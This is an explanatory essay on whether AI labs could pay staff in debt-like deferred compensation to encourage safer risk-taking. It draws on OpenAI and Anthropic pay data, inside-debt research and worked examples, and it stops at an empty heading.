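# Debt-like deferred pay for AI lab employees

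## Deferred pay as money the employer owes, and how AI labs pay today

Deferred pay is pay that an employee earns now and receives later. When an employer promises a fixed sum on a future date and sets no money aside for it, the employee has in effect lent the employer part of their salary, and gets it back only if the employer can still pay. In finance, money that a firm owes its own managers or employees is called inside debt. Unfunded pensions are the classic example, and cash bonuses that a firm holds back for some years can work the same way. Economists have studied inside debt mostly among chief executives and bankers, because they suspect that people want a firm to take fewer risks when it owes them money.

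AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay their staff largely in shares and rights to shares, which reward growth. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to pay AI lab staff in inside debt, so the case for it has to draw on older research on other kinds of firm.

### One employee, three claims

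An engineer at an AI lab might hold three things, each worth $100,000 today: cash in a bank account, shares in the lab, and the lab's written promise to pay a fixed sum in five years. The cash earns 4 percent a year, about the same as a safe government bond. The promise has to offer more because the lab may be unable to pay, so it grows at 7 percent a year, to about $140,000. The extra three percentage points are a credit spread, the additional yearly interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond, largely for the risk that it won't repay. All the figures are invented.

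| What the engineer holds | Lab triples in value | Lab stagnates | Lab goes bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash in the bank | $122,000 | $122,000 | $122,000 |
| Shares in the lab | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The lab's promise of $140,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 | $56,000 |

If the lab has roughly a 22 percent chance of tripling, a 57 percent chance of stagnating and a 21 percent chance of going bankrupt, each of the three holdings pays about $122,000 on average. An engineer who did not mind risk would then value them equally today.

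The shares are equity, which means part-ownership of the company and a claim on whatever is left after it has paid everyone else. The promise is debt, a fixed sum due on a fixed date. It stays at $140,000 however well the lab does. If the lab lost half its value but could still pay its bills, the engineer would still be owed $140,000, while the shares would drop to $50,000. An option, which is the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance (the exercise price), is even more sensitive to the lab's value than a share. An option on the engineer's $100,000 of shares, with today's value as the exercise price, would bring $200,000 if the lab tripled in value and nothing if it stagnated or failed.

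If the employer goes bankrupt, the engineer may not receive the full amount promised. A firm defaults when it fails to pay what it owes on time. Its creditors then divide what remains, starting with secured lenders, who hold a pledge on particular assets such as buildings or computer chips. The engineer has no such pledge and is therefore an unsecured creditor, paid after the secured lenders but before the shareholders. The recovery rate is the share of a debt that creditors get back, and the $56,000 in the table assumes a rate of 40 percent.

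Employees usually earn full ownership of such claims over time, a process called vesting. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports a typical example: Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest vesting monthly over the next three years. Payment can come well after vesting. An engineer with a fully vested right to $140,000 may still wait years for the money, and is the lab's creditor until it is paid.

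### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to documents OpenAI shared with investors and the Wall Street Journal reported on. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, relays the Journal's finding that this was about seven times Google's inflation-adjusted figure for 2003, the year before it listed, and about 34 times the typical figure at 18 other large technology companies before they listed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that stock pay could reach 46 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, compared with about 6 percent at a typical technology company just before listing. OpenAI expected its total stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030.

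Competition for researchers explains much of this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had begun offering packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in rare cases up to $1 billion, and hired away more than 20 OpenAI employees. OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-time bonuses for some research and engineering staff, a few of them worth millions. It also told staff it would drop its requirement that they work six months before any equity vested. A lab that has just dropped a six-month wait would not easily persuade staff to accept a five-year one.

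More is public about Anthropic because the company filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Its outstanding options had a total intrinsic value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Intrinsic value is the estimated value of the shares minus the exercise price, so the total is roughly what holders would have gained, before tax, by exercising every option that day. Vested options made up $50.1 billion of it. Anthropic had 5,300 staff on 30 September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024.

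Dividing the option value by the headcount gives about $18.5 million a person, but this average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Most of the staff arrived after 2024, and the exercise price of new options rose steeply in that time, from $2.38 for the chief executive's grant of June 2025 to $17.66 for the grants of February 2026, according to Financial Express. The filing does not break the total down by holder.

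Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once the holder has met the vesting conditions. On 30 June it still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for them, over an average of slightly more than two years. These units are equity pay because the company owes a number of shares whose future value is unknown.

The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.89, and the company later sold shares to the public at $83. The share price would have to fall by more than 96 percent from that level before the average option became worthless. If their companies stagnate, the engineer in the example gets nothing from the option, while a long-serving Anthropic employee still holds very valuable ones. When the share price is this far above the exercise price, options behave almost exactly like shares. Any argument for replacing equity with debt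 has to begin from the fact that the holders of such options already have a great deal to lose.

Anthropic's top executives receive a similar mix. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million for 2025, of which $654,167 was salary and about $13.3 million was restricted stock units and options. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026), Anthropic says that paying executives mainly in equity that vests over time is meant to keep them and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The company is also preparing a plan that would let other employees spend up to 15 percent of their pay on its shares at a 15 percent discount.

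### Turning shares into cash

Until a company goes public, its employees can sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. This is usually a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy shares at a set price. Wilson (2026), citing The Information in *AI liquidity*, reports that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out an estimated $14 billion over five years by June 2026. OpenAI had held at least eight sales by then, and Anthropic far fewer.

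The terms of employee share sales have loosened as the sums have grown. Anthropic's first buyback, in May 2025, let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell up to 20 percent of their shares, up to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI raised its limit per person from $10 million to $30 million for its October 2025 sale. More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the new limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares with its own cash instead of bringing in investors.

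| Sale | Amount | Company valuation | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Walter |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | The Decoder |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Walter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $350 billion | IBTimes UK; Wilson |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Walter |

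Anyone who sold shares in Anthropic's April tender got $25.91 each, less than a third of the price at which the company listed seven months later. In the terms of the engineer's example, such a sale turns shares into money in the bank. The seller then gains less if the lab does well and loses less if it does badly, and the lab takes on no debt to the seller.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all the shares that options and similar rights could still create, according to The Tech Portal. The price reached $115 on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). By the following Tuesday it had been as low as $80.01, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site. The low was 30 percent below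 the high within four trading days, while the amount owed under a promise to pay $140,000 in five years would not have changed.

Most employees could do little about the swing, because of the lock-up, an agreement that stops existing holders from selling for a period after a listing. Anthropic's comes off in stages:

- Employees other than the co-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading.
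- A further 35 percent comes free after the company publishes its results for 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* ties this release to the first quarterly results after the listing, which may well be the same announcement.
- The largest single release, up to about 3 billion shares across all holders, follows the results for the first quarter of 2027 and comes on 17 May 2027 at the latest.
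- The co-founders, and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company, face restrictions for up to 365 days.

After the early windows, most employees will also have to sell through a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is asking many employees to wait 60. The company also forbids its executives to hedge by buying contracts that pay out when its shares fall, so they cannot privately swap their equity for something steadier. These rules delay the money without fixing the amount, so an employee under a lock-up has deferred pay in the everyday sense but remains a shareholder throughout the wait.

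### Pensions and deferred cash

Anthropic has a 401(k), the standard American retirement plan, in which employee and employer pay into an account that belongs to the employee. The plan's Department of Labor filing for 2024, *Form 5500 Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025), reports net assets of $35.1 million, or about $44,000 for each of the 803 people with a balance. Nearly all of the money was in Vanguard mutual funds, and none was in Anthropic shares. An outside custodian holds it, so it would remain intact if Anthropic went bankrupt. The only part that resembles inside debt is $265,695 of employer contributions that Anthropic had not yet paid in at the end of the year.

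A pension or deferred-cash plan for Anthropic's leaders would have to appear in the pay section of the prospectus. *Executive Compensation*, a drafting guide from the law firm Cooley, lists pension benefits and nonqualified deferred compensation among the required disclosures for a company's named executives. Nonqualified deferred compensation is deferred pay, usually unfunded, that falls outside the tax rules for plans like the 401(k). Anthropic could disclose less as a smaller reporting company or an emerging growth company, but it claims neither status on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

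Press accounts of that section mention no such plan. Financial Express lists salaries, options, stock units, security costs, severance and a $14,000 contribution to each executive's 401(k), but no pension or deferred cash. Rao's figures support this, because his reported total for 2025, $720,250, is exactly his salary plus the $14,000. That leaves no room for a growing pension or a company contribution to a deferred-pay account. He could still have deferred part of his own salary, since companies report deferred salary as salary. The disclosure rule also covers only the named executives, so a plan for ordinary staff could exist without appearing there, though nothing in the coverage suggests one.

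Severance is the nearest thing to a fixed claim on the company. Under agreements signed in October 2026, Anthropic would owe Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, 24 months of salary each, but only if it dismissed them without cause or they resigned for good reason. At their current salary of $1.38 million, each would receive about $2.8 million, which is small compared with the equity either of them holds.

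Suppose a lab replaced a quarter of an engineer's yearly stock grant with a fixed sum due in five years, equal in value on the day and backed only by the lab's ability to pay. The larger change for the engineer is that they would no longer gain on that quarter if the lab tripled in value. Fear of losing money could not fully explain a change in what they want the lab to do, because bankruptcy hurts the holder of either claim and hurts the shareholder more. For the swap to make AI development safer, such a change in pay has to alter what ordinary employees prefer, as well as executives, and those employees must be able to influence the lab's decisions. Harm from AI must also threaten the lab's ability to pay its debts, and fear of default must push people towards safety, when it could also push them to rush out the next product.

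## Why people who are owed money by their firm prefer less risk

Shareholders and creditors divide a firm's gains and losses unevenly, so a risk that suits one group can hurt the other. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and owes its creditors 60, so its shares are worth 40. Its managers can carry on as they are or take a gamble that leaves the firm worth either 150 or 30, with equal chances.

| | No gamble | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average with the gamble |
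| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole firm | 100 | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Creditors | 60 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Shareholders | 40 | 90 | 0 | 45 |

On average, the gamble loses 10 overall, but shareholders gain 5 while creditors lose 15. Shareholders keep everything above the 60 that the firm owes if the gamble succeeds, but lose only their 40 if it fails, because the law does not make them cover the company's unpaid debts. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means taking a gamble whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall largely on creditors.

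Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of their own. They pointed out that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000. They also showed that shareholders gain from a wasteful gamble only if the creditors lose more than the firm as a whole does. Here the creditors lose 15 and the firm loses 10, so the shareholders gain 5.

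A gamble can move money from creditors to shareholders even if it doesn't lower the firm's average value. If the good outcome were 170 instead of 150, the firm would be worth 100 on average, as before, but the shares would rise from 40 to 55 and the debt would fall from 60 to 45. Jensen and Meckling explained this by treating shares as a kind of option. The shareholders can "buy" the firm from its creditors by paying the 60, and they will do so only if the firm is worth more than that. A wider spread of outcomes makes any option more valuable, since its holder can choose not to buy when the outcome is bad.

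Lenders can anticipate the gamble, and if they do, they will lend only 45 in return for a promise of 60 (ignoring interest). An owner setting up the firm then has 45 in cash and shares worth 45, or 90 in total. With a believable promise not to gamble, the total would have been 100. The owner therefore bears the loss of 10, and has a reason to look for a way to make that promise believable.

Creditors can protect themselves partly through covenants, which are loan terms that restrict what the borrower may do. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could protect creditors fully, because managers make decisions all the time and a contract that covered every risky one would leave the creditors more or less running the company. Edmans (2016), in *Should we pay CEOs with debt?*, observed that covenants can limit how much a firm invests but can't separate good investments from bad ones. A manager's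 reputation also helps, because lenders charge more to someone who has cheated them before, but that threat weakens as the manager nears the end of a career.

### Giving the manager part of the debt

A more direct remedy is to make the manager one of the creditors. Jensen and Meckling discussed this only briefly, after a colleague, David Henderson, asked why their theory left out debt held by managers. They replied that a manager who held the same fraction of the firm's debt as of its shares would have no reason to move value between creditors and shareholders.

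In the example, a manager with 1 percent of the shares gains 0.05 from the gamble. A manager with 1 percent of both the shares and the debt gains 0.05 on the shares but loses 0.15 on the debt. The net loss of 0.10 is 1 percent of the firm's loss. Someone who holds equal fractions of both therefore cares only about the total value of the shares and debt.

The manager would lose on average from this gamble even with a somewhat smaller fraction of the debt than of the shares. With a fraction *a* of the shares and a fraction *b* of the debt, the manager gains 5*a* − 15*b* on average, which is negative whenever *b* is more than a third of *a*. A less wasteful gamble is harder to deter. If the good outcome were 168, the firm would lose only 1 on average, and deterring the manager would require *b* to be at least 93 percent of *a*.

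Researchers summarise a manager's position with the relative debt ratio:

relative debt ratio = (manager's inside debt ÷ manager's equity) ÷ (firm's debt ÷ firm's equity)

The manager with 1 percent of everything has 0.6 in debt and 0.4 in shares, a ratio of 1.5. The firm's own ratio is 60 to 40, also 1.5, and dividing the manager's ratio by the firm's gives a relative debt ratio of 1. This relative ratio always equals the manager's fraction of the debt divided by their fraction of the shares, so the original gamble stops being attractive once the relative debt ratio passes one third.

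When the ratio is above 1, meaning the manager holds a larger share of the firm's debt than of its stock, the manager can become too cautious. Suppose the good outcome is 180, which means the gamble raises the firm's average value from 100 to 105. A manager with 1 percent of the shares and 2 percent of the debt gains 0.20 on the shares but loses 0.30 on the debt, and so turns the project down even though it would make the firm more valuable on average. Jensen and Meckling thought something like this might explain the common complaint that managers of large companies are too timid, and they suggested stock options as a remedy.

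An employee's claim can be more exposed to loss than the average creditor's. *CEO Equity vs. Inside Debt and the Dynamics of Firm Performance* (Pollock, Switzer and Wang, 2021) suggests that managers may have a stronger reason than senior lenders to avoid bankruptcy, because unfunded pensions rank low among the claims on a bankrupt firm. If half of the 60 owed in the example were secured, the secured lenders would take the entire 30 left after a failed gamble, and an employee with an unsecured promise would get nothing.

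The relative debt ratio also has a flaw: its formula includes the firm's own borrowing, so when a firm borrows more, its manager's ratio falls even if the manager's pay hasn't changed. Brisker and Wang (2017) warn in *CEO’s Inside Debt and Dynamics of Capital Structure* that this can make inside debt appear to reduce borrowing when the link is only arithmetic. They instead divide a chief executive's inside debt by total incentive pay, which leaves out the firm's borrowing.

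Formal contracts requiring matching debt and equity were not common, which is odd if the arrangement works so well. Jensen and Meckling guessed that a salary already partly serves the same purpose. It is a fairly fixed payment that may stop if the firm fails, so a manager who relies on it is in something like the position of a lender to the firm. They could not say how large a loan a given job was equivalent to. The equivalent loan is probably small for an AI researcher whom several rival labs would hire within weeks.

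### Why a bonus for staying solvent is not enough

Jensen and Meckling admitted that they had not managed to include inside debt in their formal analysis. Edmans and Liu (2011) built a model around it in *Inside Debt*. In the model, a manager chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and also decides how hard to work. If only the choice of project mattered, Edmans and Liu would agree with the matching rule, under which a manager with 2 percent of the shares should have 2 percent of the debt.

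Earlier researchers had proposed a simpler solution, a bonus that the manager receives only if the firm stays solvent. This can work in a healthy firm. A bonus of 0.5 would stop the manager with 1 percent of the shares from taking the original gamble, because a 50 percent chance of losing the bonus costs the manager 0.25 on average, while the manager's shares gain only 0.05.

It works badly once the firm is in trouble. Suppose the same firm still owes 60 but, after a terrible year, is worth only 50. If the manager closes it in an orderly way, the creditors recover 50 of their 60. The manager could instead make a last bet with a 10 percent chance of bringing the firm back to 100 and a 90 percent chance of leaving it worth 10.

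| What the manager holds | Average payoff from orderly closure | Average payoff from the last bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent of the shares | 0 | 0.04 |
| A bonus of 0.5 for staying solvent | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 percent of the debt | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The bet cuts the firm's average value from 50 to 19, but a manager holding shares or the bonus still gains from taking it, because both are already worthless unless something dramatic happens. This is usually called gambling for resurrection. Only the debt gives the manager a reason to stop, since it pays more when the firm has more left. Edmans and Liu object that the bonus depends on whether the firm goes bankrupt but not on how much is left if it does. In Edmans's illustration, the manager loses the same bonus whether creditors recover 80 cents on the dollar or 10 cents.

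The threat of being fired has the same weakness, since a bankrupt firm's chief executive is likely to lose the job either way. A fixed wage may not help either. Zhao points out in *Inside debt and managerial risk taking* that it can fall to zero at default, or stay the same however much value remains, so it may give the manager little reason to save what is left. Zhao ties inside debt's advantage over a wage to highly skilled managers, whose work can make a large difference to a failing firm.

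### Why most managers should still hold more equity than debt

The matching rule breaks down when the manager's effort affects the firm's value. Suppose hard work adds 10 to the value of the healthy firm that is worth 100 and owes 60. The creditors were already going to get their 60, so the whole 10 goes to the shareholders. A manager with 1 percent of the shares gains 0.10 from the extra work, but one with 1 percent of the debt gains nothing. Each dollar of pay moved from shares into debt therefore weakens the manager's incentive to work hard.

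Edmans and Liu therefore find that equal fractions are usually inefficient and that pay should lean towards equity in most cases, even though this leaves some temptation to gamble. In an example Edmans gives, a firm is financed with 60 percent equity and 40 percent debt, and the best pay for its chief executive might be 80 percent equity and 20 percent debt, a relative debt ratio of 0.375. A manager with the same ratio at the firm in the first table would still turn down the gamble, but only just.

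The lean is toward debt instead when bankruptcy is likely, because the creditors then bear most of the change in the firm's value, or when the manager's work mainly affects what would be left after a failure. Suppose the firm has already taken the original gamble, and a precaution would raise its value in the bad outcome from 30 to 42. On average the creditors gain 6 and the shareholders gain nothing, so a manager paid only in shares has no financial incentive to take the precaution. A manager who holds 1 percent of the debt gains 0.06.

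Edmans and Liu's own, less dramatic examples include getting rid of assets outside the main business, and leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a mature company largely with borrowed money. *Paying for Performance in Bankruptcy* (Listokin, 2007) makes a related legal case for paying the chief executives of bankrupt companies in debt, because they both run the company and help write its reorganisation plan. The insurer AIG tried a version of this after its government rescue. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 80 percent of the value of its new bonus units depended on its junior debt, which is repaid after other debt, and the rest on its shares.

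When a manager is paid in both shares and debt, the balance between them also adjusts by itself. Debt is a small part of the total when the firm does well, because the shares have grown. If the firm does badly, the shares lose value and debt makes up most of what the manager has left, at the time when creditors most need protection.

In Edmans and Liu's model, shareholders set the manager's pay and benefit from including some inside debt (money the firm owes the manager), because lenders charge less when they trust the manager not to gamble. The best share of inside debt is lower for young, growing firms, where taking risks creates much of the value, and higher for firms that have borrowed heavily. A fast-growing AI lab with little borrowing would therefore pay mostly in equity. But the model looks for the pay that maximises the firm's value to the people who finance it, which is a different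 goal from preventing AI accidents.

### A firm with almost no debt

If the firm owes 2 instead of 60, its shares are worth 98 before the original gamble and either 148 or 28 after it, which averages 88. The creditors receive their 2 in either case, so the shareholders bear the full loss of 10, and a manager paid only in shares would now reject the gamble.

With so few creditors, shareholders have hardly anyone to push losses onto. They can gain from a wasteful gamble only if creditors lose more than the firm as a whole does, and these creditors have only 2 to lose. Equity is close to linear here, meaning shareholders gain or lose nearly a full dollar for each dollar the firm gains or loses. So the problem Jensen and Meckling wanted to solve is largely gone.

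The matching rule is then almost useless as a guide to pay. At this firm, an employee with as much deferred pay as equity would have a relative debt ratio of 49, and one with a dollar of deferred pay for every ten dollars of equity would have a ratio of 4.9. Both employees are too cautious by Jensen and Meckling's standard. If inside debt makes people more careful at such a firm, it must do so by making success less rewarding to them.

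For example, an employee might hold shares worth *E* and a deferred claim worth *D* that the firm is certain to pay if nothing changes. A risky project would raise the share price by a fraction *g* if it worked. With probability *q*, it would fail and bankrupt the firm. The shares would then be worthless, and the claim would pay a fraction *R* of its value, the recovery rate.

Success brings the employee *gE*, all of it from the shares. Failure costs *E* on the shares and (1 − *R*)*D* on the claim. A risk-neutral employee, meaning one who cares only about the average result, accepts the project as long as

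(1 − *q*) × *gE* ≥ *q* × (*E* + (1 − *R*)*D*)

Solving for *q* gives the highest probability of failure that the employee will accept:

*q*\* = *gE* / (*gE* + *E* + (1 − *R*)*D*)

Suppose the project raises the share price by 20 percent. The recovery rate is 40 percent, as in the engineer's example. The first four employees in the table each have total pay of 10. The fifth has 10 in shares plus a deferred claim of 1.

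| Shares | Deferred claim | Gain if the project works | Loss if it fails | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 5.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 15.9% |

Replacing shares with debt makes a large difference, while adding debt on top of the shares makes very little. The formula depends only on the ratio of debt to shares. An employee who kept all 10 in shares would need another 10 in deferred claims to reach the 11.1 percent limit, or another 40 to reach 5.6 percent.

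The employee with half in shares and half in deferred pay loses less in bankruptcy than the one paid entirely in shares, 8 compared with 10. They are still more cautious, because their gain from success is half as large while their loss is only a fifth smaller. Swapping half the shares for money in the bank would not have this effect, because it would halve both the gain and the loss, and the highest failure risk they would accept would stay at 16.7 percent. Deferred pay makes a risk-neutral employee more cautious only if they could lose some of it in bankruptcy. If the recovery rate were 90 percent, the employee with half in deferred pay would accept a failure risk of up to 15.4 percent.

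Newly granted options are an exception to the claim that small additions hardly matter. When the exercise price equals today's share price, the holder gains 2 if the project works and loses nothing if it fails, so they would accept almost any risk. Adding a deferred claim of 1 gives them something to lose, which lowers the highest chance of failure they would accept to a still alarming 77 percent. The Anthropic options described earlier, however, behave like the shares in the table.

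This caution costs shareholders money. A project with a 10 percent chance of failure and a 20 percent gain if it succeeds would raise the value of a debt-free firm by 8 percent on average, but the employee who holds 2 in shares and is owed 8 would turn it down. Shareholders who cared only about their own returns would have no reason to pay for that preference, and because the firm has few lenders to reassure, cheaper loans wouldn't make up much of the lost money.

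Replacing shares with debt makes an employee pickier about which risks the firm should take, but it also weakens their financial reason to reduce the risks it has already taken. Once a project is under way, each percentage point cut from its chance of failure is worth 0.12 to an employee paid entirely in shares, 0.09 to one paid half in shares and half in debt, and 0.06 to one paid entirely in debt. Shareholders benefit more because they avoid a larger loss and also become more likely to collect the gain. Adding a debt claim of 1 on top of the shares, rather than replacing any of them, raises the value slightly, from 0.12 to 0.126.

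### Fear of loss, harm to others and personal beliefs

Most people are not risk-neutral about money that makes up a large part of their wealth. Brisker and Wang raise this against Edmans and Liu, who model managers as caring only about their average payoff. Managers often have their savings, reputation and career tied to a single firm, so they may already be more cautious than shareholders would like. Brisker and Wang conclude that shareholders should want less inside debt than Jensen and Meckling's rule implies.

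Risk aversion changes the numbers in the table substantially. If the employee has other savings of 5, and each doubling of their wealth adds the same amount to their wellbeing (a common textbook assumption), the employee with 10 in shares accepts a failure risk of at most 10.2 percent, down from 16.7 percent. Moving half of the shares into debt lowers this limit to 7.8 percent, while selling half for cash raises it to 13.7 percent, because the employee keeps the cash if the firm fails. On these assumptions, the tender offers that let OpenAI and Anthropic staff sell shares may have made the sellers less worried about their employer going bankrupt.

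The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the firm. If a failed project also did them damage equal to the firm's value, then counting everyone's losses, it would be worth doing only if its chance of failure were below 9.1 percent. An employee with 3.75 in shares and 6.25 in debt would have the same limit, so in principle the right mix of pay could make staff act as though they were counting the damage. This works only if the damage and the bankruptcy happen together, because if the firm survives, the employee still receives the full deferred sum, no matter who else was hurt. The calculation also ignores benefits to outsiders if the project succeeds, which would be a reason to accept more risk.

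Finally, the formula counts only what an employee stands to gain or lose financially. An engineer who believes a model could kill people may refuse to work on it whatever their shares are worth, and another who expects the same model to cure diseases may push ahead even with most of their pay at risk. Moving a quarter of the annual stock grant into debt could matter very little to either of them. It seems more likely to sway someone who is undecided and would otherwise choose based on the share price.

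## Which forms of deferred pay really behave like debt

The engineer's promise of $140,000 encourages caution only because bankruptcy would cut it to $56,000. Some pay that companies call a pension or deferred compensation would come through a bankruptcy intact, and some of it rises and falls with the share price. Jackson and Honigsberg (2014), in *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay*, argued that retirement pay gives managers a creditor's interests only if it leaves them in roughly a creditor's position. Their conditions translate into four tests:

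- Is the sum fixed, whatever happens to the share price?
- Is the promise unfunded, meaning that the employer has put no money where its other creditors can't reach it?
- Is it unsecured, with no collateral, insurance or outside guarantee behind it?
- Is it locked in until a late date, so that the employee can't take the money when trouble starts?

A promise of deferred pay can be unfunded but still secured. For example, a company could set no money aside for it but buy a bank guarantee that pays staff if the company fails.

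### When the sum moves with the share price

US executives can often defer part of their salary or bonus into an account whose balance grows in line with investments they pick, which may include the company's own shares. Companies must publish what each executive's account earned each year, but not which investments the executive chose. Jackson and Honigsberg compared those earnings with the return on the company's shares, using filings from 2006 to 2011 that covered more than 19,000 executives at over 2,100 companies.

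The average deferral account gained 24 percent in 2006 and lost 24 percent in 2008, which a fixed claim would not do. About 4,000 executives had at least three years of returns, and for more than 1,200 of them the account moved almost exactly with the company's stock. The average debt-to-equity ratio for those 1,200 was 1.12 if their accounts count as debt, but 0.30 if they count as shares. The figure of 1,200 is rough, because three yearly returns can match the stock's by chance and a broad market fund also moves with many companies' shares. Still, the link to the company's own stock remained strong in regressions that allowed for other investments. Research that counts every deferral account as inside debt will therefore overstate how much inside debt executives hold.

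Deferred pay that tracks a general index fund is only partly like debt. The amount isn't fixed, but the holder still loses money if the employer fails and gains nothing extra if the employer does very well.

The right to switch investments causes a different problem. Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues (2016), in *Abandon Ship*, studied chief executives at 1,740 US firms between 2006 and 2015. Deferral accounts generally tracked the company's stock, but much less closely when the company was in distress. Distressed firms where the link had weakened also had riskier assets and higher bond spreads. Cambrea and colleagues think executives had hedged by switching out of company stock, and then had less reason to be careful. They infer the switching from returns, though, and in their model the hedge pays out when the firm defaults. A bankrupt company could not pay an unsecured account in full,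 so the explanation works only if executives had some further protection or withdrew their money first.

### Getting out before the crash

Jackson and Honigsberg could estimate the pension payout schedule of 498 executives who left their firms. More than 110 of them took everything in the year they left. The median executive took 38 percent that year, which implies full payment within three years. Payouts were faster at riskier firms on all five measures of risk they tried, including share price volatility and the cost of insuring the company's debt. Executives at riskier firms may ask for their money sooner, or fast payouts may make executives careless, and the data can't separate the two.

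A pension that falls due when an employee leaves has another weakness. Employees often choose when to leave, so an engineer who saw trouble ahead could resign to collect the money. Paying on a fixed calendar date prevents this.

Contracts usually forbid early withdrawal, but boards can amend them. In the weeks before Enron's bankruptcy in 2001, its top executives withdrew more than $53 million in retirement pay. Congress responded with Section 409A of the tax code, which imposes a 20 percent penalty tax on people who take deferred pay early.

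Some executives will still find the penalty worth paying. In Jackson and Honigsberg's example, an executive due $10 million sees a 30 percent chance of bankruptcy, in which creditors would lose 40 percent. Waiting costs $1.2 million on average and the penalty costs $2 million, so the executive waits. If the chance of bankruptcy were 50 percent and the loss 60 percent, waiting would cost $3 million and the executive would take the money. Ignoring other taxes and risk aversion, withdrawal pays when

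chance of bankruptcy × share of the claim lost in bankruptcy > 20 percent

The engineer, who would lose 60 percent, would want to withdraw once the chance of bankruptcy passed one in three.

The option to withdraw deferred pay early weakens the incentive to avoid risk even before anyone uses it. In the previous section, an employee with 5 in shares and 5 in deferred pay accepted a failure risk of up to 11.1 percent. If that employee could always see failure coming and withdraw the deferred pay at the 20 percent penalty, the same formula would give a limit of 14.3 percent. If withdrawal were free, the deferred half would be equivalent to cash, and the limit would return to 16.7 percent.

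A bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover money that a company paid shortly before it failed. The Bankruptcy Code generally lets the trustee go back a year for payments to insiders, such as directors and senior officers, but only 90 days for payments to anyone else. Recoveries can be small. Enron paid key employees an estimated $73 million in bonuses less than a week before its bankruptcy, and by December 2003 only $7 million had been recovered from former employees.

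Locking the claim in has a drawback. Alces and Galle (2012), in *The false promise of risk-reducing incentive pay*, point out that companies can't easily cancel deferred pay, so an executive may still hold it after the firm has repaid its lenders, when the caution it encourages no longer benefits anyone. This objection is weaker at an AI lab, where the caution would be meant to protect people outside the firm.

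### Seven kinds of pay compared

An ordinary company pension in the United States sits in a separate trust, and a federal insurer covers much of any shortfall. Senior staff may also have a supplemental executive retirement plan (SERP), a second pension that the company usually leaves unfunded.

| Kind of pay | Fixed? | Unfunded? | Unsecured? | Locked in until late? | What it behaves like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
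| Ordinary funded pension | Yes | No | Mostly no | Yes | Savings held elsewhere |
| SERP | Yes | Usually | Usually | Depends on the payout schedule | Debt, unless it pays out on departure |
| Deferred cash at a set interest rate | Yes | Usually | Usually | Depends on the date | Debt, if the date is late |
| Deferred cash that tracks the company's shares | No | Usually | Usually | Depends on the date | Shares |
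| Deferred cash open to early withdrawal | Yes | Usually | Usually | No | Money in the bank |
| Restricted stock units | No | Usually | Ranks with shares | Until vesting | Shares |
| Retention bonus | Yes | Usually | Usually | Until vesting | Debt that the employee forfeits by quitting |

Restricted stock units look a little like debt, since the company owes something on a set date. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, former employees claimed the value of their undelivered units as creditors. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the employees ranked with the shareholders.

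A retention bonus is a fixed amount, but an employee is far more likely to lose it by changing jobs than through the employer's bankruptcy. An engineer who expects to move next year has little reason to care whether the lab can pay its bills in year five.

### What lenders made of the difference

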